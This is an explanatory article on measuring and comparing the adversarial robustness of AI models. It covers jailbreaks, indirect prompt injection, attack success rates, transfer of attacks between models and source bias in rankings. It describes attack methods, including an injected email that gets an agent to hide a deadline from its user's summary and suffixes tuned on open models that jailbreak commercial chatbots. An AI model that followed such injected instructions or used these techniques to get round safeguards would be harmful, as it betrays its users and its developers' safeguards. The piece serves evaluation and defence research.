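# Comparing the robustness of AI models when the attacks were tuned against a different model

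## What does it mean to say that one model is more robust than another?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as its makers intend when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A model can be accurate on nearly all everyday inputs and still be easy to break on purpose. To measure robustness, researchers run a collection of attacks against a model, count how many work and, if they test several, rank the models. Many such rankings now compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a model reads data and takes actions for a user, such as sending email). The meaning of a ranking depends on which attacks the researchers ran, where those attacks came from and what they counted as success.

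### Altered images, jailbreaks and injected instructions

The idea is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to 2004 work on spam filters and some earlier theory. But much of the vocabulary comes from image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled a whole set of them "ostrich".

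Such an input is called an adversarial example, and its effect depends on which change is made, hardly at all on the size of the change. The same researchers added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes designed to fool a particular network fooled it every time, though they were only about a sixteenth as large as the noise.

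For image classifiers, robustness had a fairly precise definition. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, and succeeds if the classifier then mislabels the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models have no natural limit, because an attacker can type anything, and no clear test of success, because whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement.

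Two kinds of attack on language models matter here. The first is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a library trains its chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The chatbot refuses when asked directly, but a reader can jailbreak it by finding an indirect wording that gets it to give the name.

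An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in data an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the weakness as an old one in computer security. Agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and the data a task requires into a single input, with no firm boundary between the two.

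In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is working against the developer's wishes, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants the attack and the user is the victim.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A model can only be called robust against a particular kind of attacker. Security researchers describe that attacker with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system and what the attacker can do to it.

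Dziemian and colleagues specify what their attackers could know and do. They ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. Contestants controlled one fixed slot in one piece of outside data, could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action to provoke, and had a single turn to provoke it. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. Because real attackers usually know much less, the organisers treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. The bound does not cover attackers who have several turns.

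Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model itself. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access further, because an attacker who sees the model's probabilities for each possible next word has much more information to guide the attack than one who sees only the finished text. NIST adds grey-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box. For instance, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

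Someone without white-box access to a model can still use white-box methods indirectly. NIST describes the usual approach, which is to train a substitute model, build the attack with full access to that substitute, and then try the attack on the real model. The source model is the one on which an attacker builds, tunes or selects an attack, and the target model is the one whose robustness is being tested. A transfer attack is built on a source model and used unchanged on a different target model.

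A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is developed against a particular target using knowledge of the target or its responses. The attacker typically tries some candidates, sees how the target reacts, keeps those that came closest to succeeding, revises them and tries again. Testers can therefore use the same adaptive procedure on five models and end up with different attack texts for each. Adapting the attack makes a large practical difference. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

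A static attack can also be a transfer attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an attack "direct" if the system used to construct it is also the one under test. If a fixed text built on model A is sent to models A and B, it is static for both, but it is a direct attack on A and a transfer attack on B. The two models therefore face different kinds of attack even though they receive identical inputs.

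### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, or ASR. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each attack succeeded, and the ASR is the share of successes, counted either per attempt or per goal. A per-attempt ASR divides successful attempts by all attempts. A per-goal ASR is the share of the attacker's goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published jailbreak rates are usually per goal, even though the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attempts.

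The choice matters a good deal. In the injection competition, Claude Opus 4.5 gave way in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of about 19,600. Per attempt, then, Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable. Per goal, contestants broke Opus on 13 of the 37 goals and Gemini on all 37, a ratio of slightly under three. (The attempt counts were also unequal, which affects the per-goal figure more.)

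Per-goal rates rise with the number of attempts, and in the simplest case we can calculate by how much. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
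| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If an attack succeeds against a model once in a hundred attempts, the model will look robust in a single-attempt test, but an attacker who tries a hundred times will succeed more often than not. Published work can involve even more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak method that samples 392 responses per request, which at p = 1% would succeed 98% of the time.

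The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k describes one goal with a fixed p. It can give the wrong result when p is an average over many goals, because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks on model A succeed 1% of the time on each of 100 goals, while attacks on model B succeed half the time on ten of those goals and never on the other ninety. At one attempt per goal, the expected success rates are 1% for A and 5% for B, so A looks five times as robust. At 100 attempts per goal, attacks have succeeded at least once on about 63 goals for A and only ten for B. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. If the attempts at each goal are independent, using the average p therefore overstates the share of goals on which attacks succeed whenever goals differ in difficulty and each gets more than one attempt.

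Real figures show the same effect. CAISI tried five injection tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got an average success rate of 57%. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%, whereas the formula would give near certainty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. From the 4.7%, the formula would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The most likely explanation is that attackers almost never achieve some of the goals, though attempts too similar to count as independent would have a similar effect.

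Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write ASR@N for the per-goal rate after N attempts. They let each goal have its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The share of goals still unbroken then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), which is far slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. A small α means that many goals have a success probability close to zero. They also observed a reversal like the one models A and B illustrate, but between two attacks on one model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another method, ADV-LLM, after one attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts.

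Counting a goal as broken if any attempt succeeds suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how dependable an attack is. Under this rule, the rate falls as attempts increase. An ASR is close to meaningless without its counting rule and number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) add in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attacks given the same number of attempts may not use equal effort, since some do a lot of computing before each attempt.

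### Three quantities under one name

Even a carefully defined ASR can be a proxy for quite different things, and people who say one model is more robust than another may mean any of them.

Most rankings report the success rate of a fixed attack pool, a set of attacks run on every model in the comparison. "More robust" then means that fewer of these attacks succeeded against the model. This rate is easy to measure and other researchers can reproduce it, but it depends on the pool as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 4.7% on the Gray Swan benchmark and 0.5% in the competition, where the total included all the contestants' failed attempts. When the organisers collected 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on all the models, 2.5% succeeded against Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, was no longer last. Its rate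 was 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier.

Security engineers usually care instead about the success of the best attack that an attacker could find within a budget of attempts, computation, money or working hours. In this sense, a more robust model is one that holds out against a better-resourced attacker. This quantity is a maximum, whereas the pool score is an average, so the best attack alone determines it, however many others fail. Nobody can observe it directly. Finding a working attack proves that the model is at least that weak, but a search may find none simply because it was poorly done.

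Nasr and colleagues go further and leave the attacker's budget practically unlimited, because they think a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors was never secure in the strong sense. Robustness can also be measured by how much money an attacker needs to achieve a fixed outcome. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For the two most robust models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain) below an estimated $14,000.

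Harm in actual use depends on how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does, and the model determines only part of that. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. The damage also varies. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files, but an average success rate gives them equal weight. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as a measure of security in deployment.

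The same two models can rank differently on these three, even if no one has made a mistake. A model may refuse every attack in a well-known pool because its developer trained it on them, yet someone who tries a new attack may break it within an hour. An expert may break another model with little effort, but that model may do little harm because it summarises recipes and has no access to anything.

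### One pool, several models

A model's score on a fixed pool of attacks is unreliable evidence of how it would fare against the best available attack when the pool was built on one of the models being compared, or on a close relative. In the paper that introduced the ostriches, for example, Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, one with two hidden layers of 100 units and one with two of 200. Their error rates on ordinary test images were similar, at 1.64% and 1.54%. The researchers then built adversarial examples on each network and tested both networks on each set.

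| Source model | Errors of the 100-unit network | Errors of the 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| 100-unit network | 100% | 6.6% |
| 200-unit network | 20.3% | 100% |

Anyone who had only the attacks in the top row would conclude that the larger network is far more robust, and anyone who had only those in the bottom row would conclude the reverse. When the researchers attacked each network directly, they had to change the images by an average of 0.058 to make the smaller network fail every time and 0.065 for the larger, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. By this measure, the larger network is only slightly more robust.

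Changing which model the attacks are built on doesn't always reverse the ranking. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared an ordinary network with a hardened one, trained to withstand adversarial examples. On attacks built on the ordinary network, the error rates were 89.4% for the ordinary network and 19.6% for the hardened one. On attacks built on the hardened network, they were 40.9% and 17.9%. The hardened network did better both times, but its lead shrank from about 70 percentage points to 23.

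Nasr and colleagues say it is common to test language models by reusing fixed sets of known jailbreaks and injections. These attacks worked on some earlier model when they were published. If a newer model does well on such a set, it may be harder to break, or it may just be unlike that earlier model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

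## Why do attacks built on one model work on others?

An attack can transfer only if the source and target models share a weakness. Szegedy and colleagues noted that one would naturally expect separately trained networks not to share one, since the exact change that fools a network should depend on accidents of its training.

To test this, the researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They attacked one network trained on the first half, changing images just enough to fool it every time. The altered images fooled a network of a different size, trained on the same half, 26% of the time. They fooled a network of the same size, trained on the other half, 6% of the time. Random noise of similar strength caused errors 2% to 3% of the time. When the researchers increased the strength of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose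 to 98% and 43%, while noise of that strength still caused errors less than 3% of the time. Shared training data helps an attack transfer but isn't required. Strength also matters, because an attack just strong enough to fool its source network often fails on others.

According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Papernot and colleagues found in 2016 that attacks also transferred between quite different kinds of classifier, not just neural networks. These included logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a new input with stored ones. The cause is therefore very unlikely to be a quirk of one network design.

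### Shared directions and fragile features

One explanation treats a picture with 784 pixels as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, which a classifier divides into regions, one or more for each label. An attack creates an adversarial example by moving the picture a short distance across the boundary between two regions. If two classifiers put their boundaries in nearly the same place, a move that crosses one will usually cross the other.

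In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many different directions an attack could take, requiring them to be at right angles so that none was a variation on another. Suppose a step causes an error if it has at least a fraction α of the effect of the best step of the same length. In a linear approximation, the number of such directions is 1/α², rounded down, up to the number of pixels. At α = 0.15, for example, there are 44. On a simple digit-reading network, they found about 44 directions per image on average, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, they found only about 15 directions on average, and about 2 of these fooled the second network.

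They also measured the gap between boundaries. In the direction of an attack, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the source network's. The attacks moved images by 5 units, easily enough to cross both boundaries. When the second network was a hardened one, the gap grew to 0.63 units, still far too small to stop the attacks.

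Two models can both be easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. Then they altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Only the quadratic classifier could use this pattern, and it came to rely on it. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but attacks built on one no longer worked on the other.

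*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similar boundaries of separately trained models to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. Some useful features are not robust. They predict the label well, but a change too small for a person to notice can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will learn these features along with visible ones such as ears and tails. Another classifier trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same features.

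In their main experiment, the researchers changed pictures imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier mislabelled them, then put them in a new training set with the false labels. A picture of a cat, for example, might be labelled "dog". The labels looked wrong to a person. Yet when the researchers chose the false labels at random, a classifier trained only on this set labelled 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The imperceptible changes must have contained real information about what dogs look like in the data.

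To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made such a set using ResNet-50 and trained five other network designs on it. Attacks built on ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set. Five designs is a small sample, and the theory doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a classifier could learn little from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a different point, arguing that the fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones.

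### Separating the target's weakness from its likeness to the source

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much each model contributes. They start from the loss, a number that is low when a classifier is confidently right and rises as it goes wrong. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which it rises as each pixel changes. Write g for the target's gradient at an image x, and δ for the change the attacker makes. If the change is small, or the loss rises in nearly a straight line, then

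loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g

Here δ · g means multiplying each pixel's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the results. An attacker who has only the source model must use the source's gradient, ĝ, instead. The best change of length ε against the source is a step in the direction of ĝ, which is δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. When the attacker uses that step on the target, the target's loss rises by about

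ε × (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε × S × R

S is the length of the target's gradient. It measures how steeply the target's loss rises in the worst direction, and it doesn't depend on the source. A direct attack on the target would raise the loss by ε × S.

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and if it is negative the attack actually lowers the target's loss. R is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that the attacker keeps by using the source. (The length of the source's gradient cancels out, so in this approximation it makes no difference how vulnerable the source is.)

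Suppose a tester attacks two targets from one source, with ε = 1, and that the same learning algorithm produced both targets.

| | Gradient length (S) | Alignment with source (R) | Rise in loss, direct attack | Rise in loss, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Target B | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Target A is twice as vulnerable as target B to a direct attack, but it looks more robust to attacks transferred from the source model because its gradient points in a different direction from the source's.

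Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, V, the variance of the source's loss across retrainings on different samples of the same data. The formula describes a single step, so it leaves V out. Most attacks, however, take many steps, searching the source's loss for a high point. When V is high, that search may end on a peak that exists only in the source, and the attack usually transfers poorly.

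The researchers tested this on classifiers that told 8s from 9s, training sources and targets on separate images. They made a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier, mainly by varying a penalty that keeps the classifier's output smooth. Simpler versions were harder to attack directly, as a smaller S would predict, and on average they also made better sources, even with only a fifth of the training data. The closer the source's and target's gradients were in direction, the more of the direct attack's effect carried over. But S is only comparable between models trained with the same algorithm, since the classifier with the longest gradient, a form of logistic regression, wasn't the most vulnerable.

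Some models were easy to fool with attacks built on almost any other model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did badly on the digits. In one tree, a decision depended on whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and nearly any attack would change that. The forests did much better at detecting malicious Android apps, where the attacker could alter only a few features of each app.

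Transfer attacks sometimes do more damage than direct ones, although the approximation implies that they can't, since R cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they corrupted training data instead of test images, and they note that others had seen it with altered inputs. An attacker can find a better attack by following the gradients of a smoother source model than by following the target's own. Tramèr and colleagues describe a related problem with some defences, which spoil the gradients an attacker would follow but leave the decision boundary roughly where it was. A direct attack that relies on those gradients may fail where a transferred one succeeds.

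### Suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots

Text doesn't allow arbitrarily small changes, so for language models the formula is at best a guide. Zou and colleagues (2023) provided the first striking evidence of transfer between chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to attack commercial ones. Their program searched for a single string of text, called a suffix, to add to the end of each of 25 harmful requests. It scored each candidate by how likely the open models were to begin complying.

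The suffixes were tuned on two sizes of Vicuna, and one was also tuned on two sizes of Guanaco. The researchers then tested them on 388 harmful requests. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) distinguishes transfer to new models from transfer to new requests, and success here required both. The table shows the share of requests that each commercial model of the time complied with.

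| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of the suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, one of which combined the other three. Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. PaLM-2's figures aren't quite comparable with the rest because the researchers sampled eight answers from it each time and counted a success if any complied.

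The choice of source models made a large difference. GPT-4 complied 13 times as often as Claude 1 when the suffix was tuned on Vicuna alone, but less often than Claude 1 when it was tuned on both Vicuna and Guanaco.

Zou and colleagues warn that the table may be misleading in making Anthropic's Claude 2 look far more robust than OpenAI's GPT models, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna was therefore in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, meaning a model trained to imitate another's outputs, and work on images had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. They proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those. They also thought that a filter in front of Claude might have blocked some requests before they reached the model.

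The search could also overfit the source models. In the run with all four source models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the score on the source models was still slowly improving.

### When attacks fail to transfer

Later work found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested strings of this kind on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. It depended heavily on how developers had trained the target to refuse. They found that models trained by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak, while those only fine-tuned on examples were much less robust. In Demontis and colleagues' terms, some of the failures may therefore reflect the target's robustness and be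 weak evidence of how similar it is to the source. *All you need to break LLMs* likewise describes attacks that use a model's gradients as generally transferring poorly.

The clearest negative result comes from models that accept both pictures and text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 such open models, searching for an image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The search always succeeded on the model being attacked, usually within 500 steps, but the image had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared the same image-processing network or language model. An image tuned against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

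The researchers found transfer only between near-copies, models that had started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data. An image built on one of these models raised the others' harmfulness scores, as judged by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built on. Training the same model further also weakened the attack. An image built on the model after one pass through the training data scored 87.5%, but after three passes the same image scored about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack. There was no transfer between two models that began identically but went through different sequences of training stages.

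Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer, close to the maximum, only when they tuned a jailbreak image against eight models that all closely resembled the target. Even that failed for the target with the different training stages. They say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Their failures fit an earlier finding about speech recognition. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, set out to explain why attacks on speech recognition fail to transfer when attacks in some other domains transfer well.

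### Predicting transfer from similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) defined model similarity and tested the definition on text. They gave 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the same 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every input ten times, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. They measured an attack's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted it as successful on the target model if its best score on that model was at least 0.5.

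To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. A language model processes a prompt by turning it into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. For each prompt, the researchers found its neighbours, the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. They scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of neighbour pairs that both models had by the number that at least one had. Identical models would score 1, and the researchers rarely saw a score above 0.5.

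They then tested how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target, by measuring how often an attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but for dissimilar models it was sometimes good and sometimes bad, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

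This measure compares attacks on the same target, so it doesn't capture how vulnerable the target is overall. Two models may be weak to the same kinds of attack even if many more attacks succeed against one than the other.

Angell and colleagues also came close to running the test Zou and colleagues had proposed. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, then checked whether attacks on the imitator worked better on the original. They tested three pairs of models from different families. In one, Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, the jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more successful on the original, as did new attacks built on the imitator. The imitator's training data included none of the original's responses to harmful requests.

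This is better evidence than a correlation, because the target stayed the same and only the source changed. It makes the suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5 more plausible, though it can't show how much of the 86.6% came from their relationship. The similarity score is also an imperfect predictor, because it is computed from only one layer of each model, and its changes during the imitation training did not exactly match the changes in transfer.

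An attack may transfer to a weak target even if the two models are not similar. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak that was built on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, which is several hundred times smaller. But OPT-125m's developers never trained it to refuse, so it might well have given an unsafe answer without the jailbreak.

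A low transfer rate is just as hard to interpret. Claude 2's 2.1% could mean that the model was hard to break, that it had little in common with Vicuna and Guanaco, or that a filter stopped the requests. A transfer rate depends on the target's similarity to the source models as well as its own weakness. To separate the two, a tester would have to attack the target directly, or at least compare attacks built on several models, some closely related to the target and some not.

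## How does the model an attack was built on bias the comparison?

When testers rank several models on one pool of attacks, they can get the order wrong because of which source models the attacks were built on. This error, called source bias, makes some models look weaker than they are and others look safer, sometimes within the same pool.

### Two pools that disagree

Suppose an attacker tunes an attack on model A for each of 100 goals and succeeds on 40. With the same effort on model B, the attacker succeeds on 60. By this direct test, B is less robust than A.

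A tester then pools the successful attacks and runs each one again on both models. A language model's output is partly random, so a few attacks fail the second time even on their own source model.

| Attacks in the pool | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 built on A | 36 (90%) | 12 (30%) |
| 60 built on B | 15 (25%) | 54 (90%) |
| All 100 | 51 (51%) | 66 (66%) |

Attacks built on A make A look three times as vulnerable as B, while attacks built on B make B look 3.6 times as vulnerable as A. The attacks built on B rank the models in the same order as the direct test but exaggerate the gap, since direct attacks succeeded only 1.5 times as often on B as on A.

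Combining the pools also gives the right order here, but that depends on the mixture. Suppose the pool has *a* attacks built on A and *b* attacks built on B, with the same success rates as before. The expected number of successes is 0.9*a* + 0.25*b* on A and 0.3*a* + 0.9*b* on B. A looks worse whenever 0.6*a* is greater than 0.65*b*, which happens when A's attacks outnumber B's by more than about 8%. If the tester includes all 40 of A's attacks but only 20 of B's, the expected success rates are 68% on A and 50% on B.

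### Choosing attacks because they beat the source

The attacker failed on 60 goals when tuning on A. Leaving those failures out of the pool raised the success rate on A from 40% to 90%, although A hadn't changed. B got no such boost from A's pool, because the attacks weren't chosen for working on B. An attack that works on B but fails on A can't get into A's pool. Selecting attacks this way makes the source model look weaker relative to the others. A tester who skipped the rerun and counted the original successes would report a 100% success rate on the source model.

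Researchers who test language understanding faced the same problem before anyone ranked chatbots by jailbreaks. Models scored so well on standard tests that some researchers built new ones from questions an existing model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that a new model could top such a test just by making different mistakes from the old model, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose them. They added that developers could aim for this, for example by avoiding the data used to build the old model.

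*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias. One of the tests it examined was ANLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In ANLI's second and third rounds, people wrote sentence pairs to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models tested on these pairs scored about as well as random guessing. RoBERTa-Large was one of the stronger models on ordinary questions, but it scored markedly worse than random guessing on these pairs because the writers had been looking for its mistakes.

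The researchers had only a couple of such hand-written tests, so they also ran a larger experiment in which a program selected the questions. The program trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and discarded the questions that enough of the classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this with 18 models as the filter, on four existing tests.

Strong filters made the questions harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed from filter to filter. Some of this change was probably noise, since on two of the tests the strong filters left all the models between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking. The strong filters also kept a larger share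 of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended more on questions with doubtful answers.

### The effect of more tuning

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, gives an idea of how source bias grows with the amount of tuning. It tests decision models, which take an instruction and some data and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score. The researchers made 10,093 altered inputs using one such model, Jev, and gave them unchanged to five others. They counted an alteration as successful only if it caused an error while two separate language models, shown the altered text, still gave the original correct answer. At least one alteration succeeded on 36.6% of the items Jev had answered correctly before. The equivalent share for the other models was between 12.5% and 22.5%.

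Eight of the methods altered text, and they differed greatly in how many times they queried Jev while searching for an alteration. The table compares Jev with Bosun, a small decision model that was not used in the search. The success rates come from a subset of alterations that had already passed the check.

| Method | Average queries to Jev per item | Success on Jev | Success on Bosun |
|---|---|---|---|
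| SCPN | 11.2 | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| StressTest | 12.5 | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| PromptAttack-S3 | 14.2 | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| PromptAttack-S2 | 15.5 | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 115 | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| TextFooler | 329 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| SememePSO | 2,027 | 37.4% | 10.7% |
| Charmer | 5,756 | 93.1% | 20.4% |

Bosun looks about twice as vulnerable as Jev with any of the four methods that search least, but Jev looks more than four times as vulnerable as Bosun with Charmer. The success rate on Bosun hardly changes across the first seven methods, while the rate on Jev rises from about 5% to 37%. Charmer's success rate on the other four models is between 13% and 28%.

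The comparison is uncontrolled because the methods alter text in different ways and the researchers ran the two that need the most computation on fewer datasets. Still, most of the extra searching seems to have found weaknesses specific to Jev.

Choosing among finished attacks can have a similar effect. Lan and colleagues picked 141 text alterations for a final test, favouring those that fooled more of the same six models, and ran them on 30 models. Jev, the only one of the six used to build the alterations, lost 71 percentage points of accuracy. The other five were used only to choose the alterations, yet four of them lost between 33 and 48 points. None of the 24 models not used in the selection lost more than 31 points.

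Part of the difference may come from the models' starting accuracy. The selection counted only errors on items that a model had first answered correctly, which favoured items that were easy for the six models and so raised their starting accuracy. But some models not used in the selection started just as high and fell much less, such as Perplexity's decision model, which went from 94% to 76%.

The discrepancy was even larger for images. The researchers tuned small pixel changes on three models together, and the changes succeeded on 56% to 65% of items for those three but only 6% for another model, StandardOne-8B. They also tested ordinary distortions, such as blur and noise, that were not tuned on any model. StandardOne-8B did worst of the five models on these, making errors on 47% of items, compared with 33% or less for the other four. This doesn't prove that StandardOne-8B would be vulnerable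 to an attack tuned on it, because resisting blur and resisting a deliberate attack are different abilities, but it does make the 6% hard to accept as a sign of general robustness.

### Relatives of the source

Source bias can also affect models closely related to the source. In their filtering experiment, Phang and colleagues trained the filter models and the scored models separately, so the two were never identical, but some pairs started from the same pretrained model. In those pairs, the scored model usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. A tester who builds attacks on one company's open model may therefore also put other models derived from it at a disadvantage.

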